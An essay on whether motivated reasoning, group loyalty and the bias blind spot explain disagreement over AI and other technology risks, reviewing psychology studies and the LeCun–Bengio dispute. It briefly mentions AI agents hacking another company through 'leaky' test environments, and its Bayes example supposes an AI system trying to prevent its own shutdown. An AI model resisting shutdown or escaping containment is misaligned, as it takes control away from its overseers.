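# Motivated reasoning and group loyalty as explanations for disagreement about technology risks

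## The claim that bias explains the disagreement, and its rivals

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion changes how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, and people who disagree about the dangers of a new technology now accuse each other of it. They say that worried people enjoy being alarmed, or that unworried people have careers that depend on the technology. A related charge is that opinion on the technology is tribal, meaning that people take their view of the risk from their group. Either charge may be true of a given dispute, but people who make these charges seldom rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the two sides having read different things.

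In the dispute over artificial intelligence, people with opposing views have attributed others' positions to bias. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Bengio fears that very capable systems could bring catastrophe, but LeCun is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun said many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, and he attributed poor decisions by people who work in AI companies to "paranoia". In January, though not in answer to LeCun, Bengio had told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that the leading AI companies believe they must stay at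 the frontier to do any good, which he said was an example of what psychologists call "motivated cognition". He said he had reasoned the same way about his own research until he began to think about his children's future. Opponents could point to a stake on each side, since LeCun has a new AI company and Bengio's nonprofit takes money from funders who worry about existential risk.

Some of the charges concern honesty more than reasoning. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes critics who call the warnings a paid influence campaign, and answers that industry insiders are promoting those critics for impure reasons. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who takes the risk seriously, lists three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: making the product sound powerful, distracting the public from present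 harms, and persuading governments to shut out smaller competitors. He replies, among other things, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, the warnings did not begin as a way to sell AI. His reply does not answer the kind of charge that Bengio makes, because people can sincerely come to believe something for the sake of their friends or their self-respect, long before there is any money in it.

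### Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning

The standard account of sincere bias comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defined a motive as any "wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one.

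Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their judgements to others. People given such instructions rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, however, the instruction helped only when it came before people saw the information. Wanting to be right also does not help people who have no better method available. Kunda cites studies in which incentives or instructions to be accurate left a bias in place, and one in which people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight than others did to irrelevant information.

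In Kunda's theory, people with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and construct new ones where they can. They do not notice that the search is lopsided, so they feel objective. Kunda and two colleagues tested the idea on introverts and extraverts. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when led to think extraversion was an advantage than when led to think introversion was. Those led to see introversion as desirable also recalled more of their own introverted moments, and recalled them faster. Yet the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, because people's memories limited how far the wish could change their view of themselves.

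People who accuse others of motivated reasoning tend to forget a limit in the theory. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". This is hard when the evidence is plentiful and clear. It is much easier when a technology's worst effects lie in the future, for the hopeful as much as for the fearful. Careful argument doesn't rule out bias either. In one study that Kunda reviews, people who expected to date one of three strangers paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and formed a more favorable view of them. Kunda suggests that they wanted both to be accurate and to think well of the person, so they thought harder but were still biased.

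### Three things people mean by "tribal"

Suppose a programmer says AI will probably destroy humanity, and all her friends say so too. An opponent who calls her view tribal could mean any of three things.

She may trust her friends as a source because they know more about AI than she does and she has found them reliable on other matters. Most people hold most of their beliefs about climate or vaccines this way, since they could not check the evidence themselves. Her belief follows her group's, but she aims for accuracy and would reconsider if her friends' predictions kept failing.

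Or her wish to belong may bias how she weighs the evidence, since she would lose some standing among people she likes if she doubted the danger. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition. It is the only one of the three that is motivated reasoning in Kunda's directional sense.

Or she may say it without believing it, to show loyalty to her group. In that case, nothing is wrong with her reasoning, and the pollster has recorded a belief she does not hold.

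Supporters of a party are more likely to endorse a policy once they learn that their party backs it. Such a party cue could work through trust, loyalty or a mere show of support, and an outside observer can't easily tell which.

One theory of party politics holds that group attachment biases belief because people who tie their interests to a coalition acquire a motive to argue for it, and unknowingly become something like its press secretaries. Independent experiments support the link between advocacy and belief. When people have an incentive to argue for a position, even one assigned at random, their beliefs soon shift towards it. Advocates can be drawn to an unpleasant conclusion if it is useful to their side, and partisans do tend to exaggerate the threats that their own party promises to fight. This undermines, as a general rule, the defence worried people often give, that nobody would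 want to believe in a catastrophe. The defence may still hold for a particular person who has no side to serve.

The theory also implies that bias will show up mostly in how people interpret facts, because a press secretary who denies plain facts soon loses her audience. During the Iraq war, a sample of Democratic and Republican voters came to agree on the number of American casualties but disagreed about whether it was high or low. Critics of such theories reply that people who trust different commentators would pick up different interpretations from them. Defenders answer that people also interpret events they have watched for themselves in their side's favor, and that someone who only wanted the truth would have little reason to prefer openly partisan news. The theory has trouble explaining why partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side's case, since a good advocate ought to study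 it. Its evidence also comes largely from contests between political parties. The theory should extend to any coalition that people want to see win, but it would take evidence to show how far the camps in the AI dispute are coalitions of that sort.

### What researchers have not settled

More than thirty years after Kunda's article, motivated reasoning looks robust, but how it works is still unclear. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) set out three open questions: what triggers it, which mental processes it involves, and how to tell that a biased judgement came from a motive.

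A threat to a person's identity is the leading candidate for what triggers motivated reasoning, yet something similar appears in simple learning tasks where no one's identity is at stake. People remember agreeable information a little better than disagreeable information, and they generally prefer sources that agree with them, but results differ widely from study to study. Reading habits are poor evidence of bias in any case, because a person may read the other side out of fairness or to collect material for a rebuttal.

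Casual accusations of motivated reasoning are hard to support because what people want to be true is usually also what they already believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the isolated test environments meant to contain them were "leaky". Someone who already feared such agents could read the same event as a warning. LeCun's reading suits his optimism, but it also follows from what he already thought about AI systems, so nobody can tell from the reading alone which of the two produced it.

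People also disagree about what "biased" means. On one view, people can reasonably examine an unwelcome study more severely than a welcome one if they have good grounds for their earlier beliefs. On another, a study's result should not affect how they judge its methods. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that no experiment can show which standard is right. Anyone who calls an opponent irrational has to state which standard the opponent has violated.

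### The rival explanations

Six explanations of disagreement need no directional goal at all.

- The two sides may have different information. An engineer who tests AI systems every day has seen behaviour that a philosopher or a senator has only read about, and the reverse holds for history and law.
- They may start from different priors. A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Someone who remembers many failed prophecies of doom will start low.
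- They may trust different sources. To a reader who thinks that AI executives exaggerate in order to sell, a warning from one of them counts for almost nothing.
- They may define the terms differently. Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker carried on a long public dispute about AI in the autumn of 2026. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, has Rand tell the two men that they agree the machine is dangerous and needs regulation, and differ only over what the machine is. Alexander fears a machine smarter than humans. "Smarter at what?" she asks.
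- They may have different periods in mind. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. A critic who hears "this decade" and a supporter who hears "this century" are judging different claims.
- They may hold different values. Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 5% can still disagree about slowing AI down, if one of them gives more weight to the cures that would come later.

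These explanations predict different results when the conditions of the dispute change. The table includes motivated reasoning and insincere talk for comparison.

| Explanation | Both sides see the same evidence | Someone pays both sides for accuracy | The two sides talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Each side credits the part it likes; the gap stays or grows | The gap shrinks somewhat | Each side concedes facts and reinterprets them |
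| Saying without believing | Public statements stay the same | The gap shrinks sharply | Little change in public, more agreement in private |
| Different information | The gap shrinks | Little change, unless people go and look things up | The gap shrinks as they swap facts |
| Different priors | Both move the same way and stay apart for some time | No change | The gap shrinks if they can explain where their priors came from |
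| Trust in different sources | Each side discounts what comes from the wrong source | Little change | The gap shrinks only if they agree on whom to trust |
| Different definitions | The gap stays | The gap closes once the payment rule fixes the terms | The gap closes once they notice |
| Different time horizons | They agree about the near future and seem to differ about the far one | The gap closes once the question has a date | The gap closes once they name the period |
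| Different values | Forecasts converge and policies do not | No change in policy views | They agree on the facts and go on disputing the policy |

Few rows in the table are unique in every column, and a real dispute usually has several causes at once. Distrust of a source can look much like motivated reasoning if researchers observe only how people respond to evidence. Paying people for accurate answers separates the two better, but imperfectly. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning only to a degree, so a gap that remains after payment may still be due to motivated reasoning. The method is also limited to nearer and smaller questions, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction.

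### Bayes' rule in odds form

A little arithmetic shows where each explanation enters. Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person gives a probability of 20% to the claim that highly capable AI agents will generally resist shutdown. That is one chance for and four against, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns of an experiment in which an AI system tried to prevent its own shutdown, and judges this result four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or even odds, so she should now give the claim a probability of 50%.

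Different priors change the odds she starts with, and different information changes which results she uses to update them. Distrust brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, because a source that would report the same thing whether or not the claim is true gives her no reason to change her odds. Different definitions and time horizons change the claim itself. Her values affect only what she then decides to do. A directional goal can lead her to give a welcome result a ratio of 4 and an equally strong unwelcome one a ratio near 1, or it can have shaped her prior years earlier. Someone who hears only her final figure cannot tell whether either has happened.

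### The order of the checks

The same opinion can have many causes, so a claim of bias needs several checks, some of which are pointless until others are done.

1. Turn the charge on one's own side first. People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, remarks that motivated reasoning may itself lead us to find it only in those who disagree with us.
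2. Find out whether opinion on the technology follows group values or party loyalty at all. If it does not, there is no tribal pattern to explain.
3. Where it does, test whether people grade the same evidence differently according to its conclusion.
4. Ask whether honest reasoners with different priors would have given the same grades.
5. Look at the effects of discussion, both among like-minded people, whom it tends to make more extreme, and between opponents, such as the AI forecasters who heard each other's arguments and still disagreed.
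6. Compare earlier forecasts with what happened, and with what the forecasters stood to gain.
7. Decide how far to discount the source, in proportion to the bias that the earlier checks have found.

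## Why people see bias in other groups and not in their own

People who blame a dispute on motivated reasoning are usually on one side of it. If the bias blind spot is as common as psychologists think, they will accuse the other side of bias whether or not the accusation is true, so their confidence is poor evidence that it is.

### The surveys

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross began by asking 24 Stanford students about eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students read descriptions that used the words "tendencies" and "effects" instead of "bias". They then rated how much they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and their average self-rating was lower for all eight biases.

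Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so the second survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with classmates in the same seminar. The gap shrank (5.05 for themselves, 5.85 for classmates) and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also claimed to be less biased than the other people travelling that day.

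People do not claim this advantage for every fault. The students rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a job will take. People notice these failings in themselves sooner or later. In the airport survey, which used a longer list, travellers likewise claimed to be less prone than others to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to the rest. The biases that people seldom notice were mostly also the more shameful ones, so the researchers could not separate the two influences.

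A follow-up study tested whether people would admit to the bias after reading about it. Ninety-one Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them were right, since about half of any group is better than its average. But the researchers estimated that at most 58% of the 79 could have been right, and 76% denied rating themselves too highly.

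The last experiment comes closest to a real dispute. Pairs of strangers took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one of them, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the good score rated the test more highly than their partner did. All the participants then read about the tendency to favor tests on which one does well, and saw both scores and both verdicts. On a seven-point scale, people in those 15 pairs rated the score's influence at 4.30 on their partner's verdict and 3.57 on their own. Most of the difference came from those told they had done well, who attributed their partners' complaints to wounded pride. A founder who has prospered in AI and a critic who has not are in something like this position, although 15 pairs of students are a small basis for generalising.

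### Where the blind spot comes from

One explanation is that people like to think well of themselves and so overlook their own biases, a distortion psychologists call self-enhancement. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, accepts that this is part of the explanation. Physicians, for instance, recognise that gifts from drug companies can sway other doctors but think that they themselves resist. She argues that two other mechanisms also contribute, and that neither requires vanity.

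Pronin calls one cause of this the introspection illusion. People who wonder whether they are biased search their own thoughts for a biased motive. Biases mostly operate without awareness, so they find none and take this as evidence that they are unbiased. They cannot observe an opponent's thoughts, so they judge him by what he does and what he stands to gain. Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks himself whether his salary affects his opinion of the risks. He remembers only arguments and concludes that it doesn't, while his critic considers the salary. If the critic then asks herself whether her standing among worried friends affects her own opinion, she too may remember only arguments.

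Pronin and her colleague Matthew Kugler tested this by asking Harvard students how they had arrived at their ratings. The students relied more on searching for thoughts and motives when rating themselves, and more on how people generally behave when rating other students. Pronin reports that the blind spot persisted even when people had detailed access to someone else's thoughts, which they treated as poor evidence about that person while treating their own thoughts as good evidence about themselves. She also reports that the blind spot disappeared when the experimenters taught people how little introspection reveals.

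The other mechanism is naive realism, the assumption that one's own view reflects the facts directly. A naive realist expects any reasonable person to agree with her. When someone disagrees, she first supposes that he lacks information. If he has heard the same facts, she concludes that something is distorting his judgement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American students considered several possible responses to terrorism. The further a fellow student's opinion was from their own, the more biased they thought that student was.

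This reasoning allows for only two explanations of disagreement, ignorance and bias. It leaves out the possibility that people have different priors, use different definitions or trust different sources. A naive realist who has ruled out ignorance will therefore infer bias too often, even if she has no wish to think badly of her opponents.

### How the accusation escalates a dispute

Kennedy and Pronin, in *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), describe a "bias-perception conflict spiral" in which people who disagree come to see each other as biased and so act more aggressively. Each side then takes the other's aggression as further evidence of bias.

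In an earlier experiment that Pronin describes, researchers led some participants to think of suicide terrorists as biased and others to think of them as objective. The first group favored bombing and ground strikes, while the second favored negotiation and diplomacy. This makes some sense, since there is little point in reasoning with people who cannot respond to reasons. In unpublished work from Pronin's laboratory, people who thought their opponent in a negotiation was biased negotiated more competitively, even when this left them worse off in some way. Attitudes to terrorists and short bargaining exercises differ greatly from a years-long argument among scientists, so the spiral is a plausible but unestablished explanation of how the AI dispute became bitter.

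### Scoring the blind spot

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) turned the surveys into a standard test covering 14 biases. For each bias, people rate how much they show it and how much the average American does, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). A person's score is the rating for the average American minus the self-rating, averaged over the 14 biases. The table shows the average ratings that 172 American online workers gave for four of the biases.

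| Tendency | Average American | Oneself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing or doing something only because many others do | 5.73 | 3.60 | 2.13 |
| Holding a belief more strongly after seeing evidence against it | 5.55 | 3.98 | 1.57 |
| Judging political candidates by one's own interests | 5.75 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| Being harder on evidence that one's own habits are dangerous | 5.31 | 4.48 | 0.83 |

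Someone who gave exactly these ratings would average 1.38 on the four items. The workers' ratings average 1.43 over all 14 items. The first row has the largest gap of the 14, and it is also the item closest to what people mean by "tribal". People are more willing to believe that others follow the crowd than to believe almost anything else on the list about them.

In a larger group of 661 people, the average score was 1.48. About 85% showed a blind spot, and only one person reliably showed the reverse. The test measures how much less biased people think they are than others. A high score does not prove that a person is mistaken, because some people really are less biased than most. Someone who rates herself and everyone else at 7 scores zero, however biased she is. Scopelliti and colleagues found that high scorers gave less weight to other people's advice and gained less from training meant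 to reduce a different bias.

### Whether intelligence protects against it

The AI dispute has very clever people on every side, but Richard West and two colleagues found in 2012 that cleverness does not help people see their own biases. People who did better on measures of cognitive ability and thoughtfulness had slightly larger blind spots, though they were generally no less prone to the biases tested. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, corrects the magazine's claim that the study showed smart people to be more biased. West and his colleagues had noted that, across the wider literature, most biases are somewhat weaker in people of higher ability.

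Later results are mixed. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers had somewhat smaller blind spots, and that verbal test scores made no reliable difference. All the relationships are weak. Myside bias, the tendency to handle evidence and arguments in a way that favors one's existing opinion, is more relevant to disputes about risk. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that its size has very little to do with intelligence, so the credentials on either side are no reason to skip the check.

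### Is the effect partly produced by the question?

Researchers have repeatedly reproduced the blind spot, including in a series of preregistered experiments in 2021, but its cause is less certain. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested three explanations in two experiments with 1,057 Canadian and American adults.

One explanation for large blind spots was that people who think they are less biased than others are right. Mandel and colleagues tested participants' susceptibility to the biases themselves. They also tested cognitive ability directly, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on people's memory of their school test scores. More able participants again had slightly larger blind spots, but Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation because lower susceptibility to the biases did not account for this.

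The introspection illusion was only a slightly better explanation. Participants said that they relied more on how people generally behave than on searching for motives, even when they rated themselves. The difference was smaller for themselves than for others, as Pronin's theory suggests, but it did not clearly reverse as she and Kugler had found. How much people favored introspection for themselves explained about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

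Mandel and colleagues found most support for a third explanation, that the questionnaire itself creates much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, then rate how strongly the average person shows it. Cooperative participants repeat what they have just read, but nothing in the description commits them to an opinion about themselves. If this explanation is right, self-ratings should vary more than ratings of others, and more people should rate others above the midpoint of the scale than rate themselves above it. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% rated others above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it.

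Neither result is strong evidence, however, since a real blind spot would also lead more people to rate others above the midpoint. The questionnaire explanation also does not easily explain why Pronin and colleagues found no such gap when they asked the same students the same kind of question about procrastination and the planning fallacy. It does not easily explain the experiment with the bogus test either, because people in that experiment judged a particular partner whose score and verdict they could see. The wording probably inflates the effect in surveys, but it is hard to say how much of the effect would remain in an ordinary argument.

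### The evidence about groups

These studies compare how people judge themselves with how they judge other individuals. There is little direct evidence on whether people also excuse their own side in a dispute between groups.

Pronin and colleagues report on a survey of Nationalists and Unionists in Northern Ireland about the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement of 1998. Partisans thought their opponents were more likely than their own side to be ruled by emotion and to distort the past. This evidence is relevant, but the report is only a few sentences long, gives no figures and describes data the researchers were still collecting. Pronin's later review cites a few studies in which people thought that ideology and personal experience had biased the other side more than their own. When they accepted that experience had influenced their own side, they saw it as a source of insight. For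 example, an engineer could say that years of building AI systems have taught him their limits, while years of thinking about superintelligence have warped a philosopher's judgement, and the philosopher could say the reverse.

Other findings suggest that people excuse some members of their group from bias more readily than others. In the first Stanford survey, students also rated one of their parents, and thought the parent about as unbiased as themselves. Mandel and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because the questionnaire had told the students nothing about their parents. Pronin and colleagues attribute it to reluctance to claim superiority over one's own family. In studies of party politics, by contrast, Pronin reports that people deny that their party sways their own opinions on policy, but recognise that it sways their peers.

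There is somewhat better evidence that groups misjudge what their opponents believe. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, Chambers, Baron and Inman studied partisans in disputes over abortion and party politics. The partisans exaggerated how far their adversaries disagreed with them, especially on the values that mattered most to their own side. Naive realists attribute wider disagreement to greater bias, so overestimating the disagreement can lead them to overestimate their opponents' bias. In an experiment on affirmative action, partisans were more interested in negotiating after seeing their adversaries' actual answers than after seeing the answers they had expected.

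### Kelly's argument that opponents must look biased

The philosopher Thomas Kelly doubts that psychology is the whole explanation. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defines an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He argues that anyone who holds a view on a contested matter will often have to regard those who disagree as biased, even without knowing anything about how they think.

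Kelly argues, roughly, that believing something means thinking it true, and therefore thinking that anyone who denies it is mistaken. A review of his book in Public Discourse (2023) gives his example of a devout student who believes the doctrines of his religion but will not say that followers of incompatible religions are wrong. Kelly calls this stance rationally unstable. On large questions, opponents disagree about many things at once, usually in the same direction. Each side therefore sees the other's supposed mistakes as a pattern in one direction, which is what Kelly means by bias.

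Suppose that Ana and Ben each estimate the probability of ten different harms from AI, and Ana's estimate is higher every time. If Ana trusts her estimates, all of Ben's are too low, which looks like bias rather than chance. Ben has the same reason to think that Ana is biased in the other direction, though neither has learned anything about how the other arrived at the estimates.

The argument works best for firm beliefs. If Ana gives one of the harms a 30% chance but admits she is half guessing, she need not think Ben's 10% is a mistake. Both estimates could be reasonable responses to poor evidence, and many opinions about the long-term risks of AI are this tentative.

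Kelly's definition of bias is also contentious. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of *Bias* imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and so makes the same wrong call against both teams. His errors are systematic, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. The reviewer adds that people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following misleading evidence, which is no sign of bias either. Kelly replies to such examples that he is capturing what is important about bias and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins, but the reviewer thinks he departs too far.

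Even on Kelly's definition, bias is much broader than motivated reasoning. Bias requires only a pattern of error, whereas motivated reasoning is one possible cause of that pattern. Ben's estimates might be too low because of his priors, or because he and Ana have read different reports. If Ana has good grounds for her own figures, she can reasonably conclude that Ben is systematically wrong. She needs separate evidence about his motives to conclude that motivated reasoning is the cause.

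Kelly gives psychologists a reason for caution. Students saw more bias in fellow students whose opinions on terrorism were further from their own, but this result cannot show whether they were making an error or just being consistent. His argument does not explain the surveys that asked people about themselves and the average American, because the people in those surveys were not disagreeing with anyone. In terms of Bayes' rule, his argument implies that the likelihood ratio of an accusation of bias is close to 1. Ana would find Ben biased whether or not he had reasoned from a motive, so her finding him biased hardly changes the odds that he did.

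### The charges in the AI dispute

People in the AI dispute have mostly based their published accusations of bias on outside evidence, as the introspection illusion would lead us to expect. LeCun pointed to people's membership of a movement, Bengio pointed to the position of the leading AI companies, and both sides in the quarrel over paid campaigns pointed to each other's backers. This is a sensible way to look for bias if the accusers also apply it to their own side.

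Accusations of financial motives need particular care, because people sometimes overestimate how much self-interest moves others. In one experiment that Pronin cites, students' own plans to give blood did not change when they were offered payment, but they assumed that it would affect their peers. The cynical explanations that Alexander lists for AI companies' warnings are the kind that people think of too easily, and so is the suggestion that a sceptic plays down the danger to protect an investment. Any of these explanations may still be true.

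LeCun's word "paranoia" is a different sort of charge, that fear has replaced reasoning. The partisans in Northern Ireland thought something similar of each other. Worried people return LeCun's charge when they say their critics are in denial.

Bengio, unusually, included himself in the charge of bias. That is to his credit, but he was describing an opinion he had already given up. An abandoned opinion may be nearly as easy to judge from the outside as an opponent's, just as people admit to the planning fallacy after the deadline has passed. It would be harder for Bengio to ask how his present fears serve him, or for LeCun to ask the same about his present calm.

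### Questions to put to one's own group

People cannot reliably find their own biases by looking inward, so most of these questions are about behavior that an outsider could check.

- What would a hostile but fair observer say that our members gain from this opinion? Friends, grants, readers and a sense of importance count as well as salaries.
- Do we apply the same rule to both sides' interests? If shares in an AI company discredit a sceptic, a grant from a worried foundation should count for something too, and the reverse.
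- Have we ruled out the duller explanations, such as different definitions, periods or sources, or did we go straight from "they have heard the arguments" to "they must be biased"?
- Can we state our opponents' position, with their own probabilities and dates, in a form that they would accept?
- When experience has shaped opinion on our side, do we call it expertise, and do we call it baggage on theirs?
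- Who among us has recently said something in public that helped the other side's case, and how did the rest of us treat them?
- Which opinion that we hold today, as opposed to one we have given up, is the likeliest to be motivated? A group that can name only other people's opinions, or its own old ones, has not yet made the check.

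## Checking whether opinion on a technology follows group values

If group loyalty drives a dispute about a technology, surveys should show that people's opinions vary with the groups they belong to and that their beliefs about unrelated risks are correlated. For example, the evidence on whether private guns prevent crime has no bearing on whether nuclear waste is safe to bury. If Americans' opinions on one predict their opinions on the other, something besides the evidence must connect them.

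### From "group" and "grid" to a questionnaire

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice the dangers that help them defend their preferred way of life. Calling an activity dangerous blames the people who do it and justifies restricting them. Someone who admires business will therefore resist the claim that a factory is poisoning a river, because accepting it would mean regulating the factory. Someone who values rank and authority will resist it too, because it implies that the people in charge have failed. Someone who thinks business makes society unequal will accept it readily.

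Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. Researchers found it hard to turn these ideas into a survey, as Kahan describes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later one for fatalism. Later researchers found that people's answers to items on the same scale were often inconsistent. A person could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory made no definite prediction about which risks that person would fear.

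Kahan and his collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two that each run between a pair of opposites, giving everyone a single position on each scale. People rate how much they agree with statements like these.

| Scale | Statement from one end | Statement from the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
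| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

Cultural cognition is the theory that people fit their beliefs about risk to their group's values. Douglas and Wildavsky had explained this fit by its usefulness to the group's way of life as a whole. Kahan instead explains it by individual psychology, mainly identity-protective cognition.

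Scores on the scales predict clusters of beliefs about unrelated topics. Kahan reports that egalitarian communitarians worry most about climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution, and hierarchical individualists worry least. The scores also predict whether Americans think guns reduce crime and whether they think abortion damages women's health, and do so better than education, income or political ideology.

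### The nanotechnology experiment of December 2006

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment with 1,862 American adults. Over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, so the researchers could watch opinions form. Surveys on climate change come too late to show how groups came to differ, because people have been hearing about it for years.

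About 1,500 of them read only a brief neutral description. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs, in random order. One, on benefits, mentioned stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other, on risks, said that research was inconclusive, but that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. The researchers compared separate groups because people asked the same question before and after reading something may change their answer to seem open-minded.

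Everyone then answered one question about whether the risks would outweigh the benefits or the benefits would outweigh the risks, and whether they would do so slightly or greatly. The table shows the average answer on a four-point scale, where a higher number means a more favorable opinion.

| Values | Without the two paragraphs | With them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
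| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The average for the whole sample was almost the same with the paragraphs (2.65) as without them (2.66), because the differences between groups cancelled out. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians did not reliably differ without the paragraphs, but with them each group took its usual position on industrial risks.

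Kahan later presented the result in percentages. Without the paragraphs, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. With the paragraphs, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model that held familiarity with nanotechnology constant. They make the gap look much larger than the averages do, since the two groups' averages ended up only 0.24 of a point apart. Anyone who remembers only the percentages will probably overestimate how much ordinary members of these groups disagreed.

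### Why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it

Kahan and colleagues found that people new to nanotechnology were, on average, no more favorable to it if they had read about it than if they had not. Some commentators had expected the public to grow more favorable as it learned more, since pollsters had noticed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology tended to approve of it. The same pattern appeared in the group that did not read the paragraphs, where 81% of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of everyone else.

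The researchers concluded that knowledge of nanotechnology and approval of it had a common cause. People who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about mad cow disease, nuclear power, private guns, genetically modified food, the internet, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to reduce fear of mad cow disease, so something else about these people must have made them both relaxed about risk in general and likely to read about new technology.

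Individualism was one such influence. Men, white people and the better educated were also more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. The researchers used a model to estimate that a white man with a doctorate and fairly strong individualist values had a 63% chance of knowing something about it, compared with 10% for an African American who was average in every other respect. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people who are keen on technology tend to hear about new technologies first.

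However, participants read only two paragraphs. The experiment counts against the idea that a little balanced information makes people favorable to a technology, but it cannot show how years of working with one would affect their views. People argue over the same question in AI. If engineers who build AI systems are calm about them, experience may have reassured them, or calm people may have been readier to take the job. Similarly, researchers who study AI's dangers and are alarmed by them may have learned something alarming, or may have chosen the field because they were already alarmed.

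### Who makes the argument

The paragraphs in the first experiment were not attributed to an author. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) tested whether it matters who makes an argument. They ran their experiment between June and August 2007 with about 1,600 American adults. They combined seven questions into a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning more concern about nanotechnology's risks.

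Half of these people took part in a simpler version of the experiment. About 400 read only a description of nanotechnology. Another 400 also read two unsigned arguments, one for suspending its development until researchers knew more about the risks and one for continuing in the meantime. Individualists who read the arguments were a little less concerned than those who did not (3.57 against 3.66), and communitarians were a little more concerned (3.76 against 3.63). Hierarchs and egalitarians barely diverged, so this version reproduced only one of the two divisions the researchers had found in December.

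The other 800 people read the same arguments, each attributed to an invented policy expert with a photograph and a list of books. One expert's books included *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another's included *People Before Profit!*. The researchers had already checked with different volunteers that people saw the intended values in each expert.

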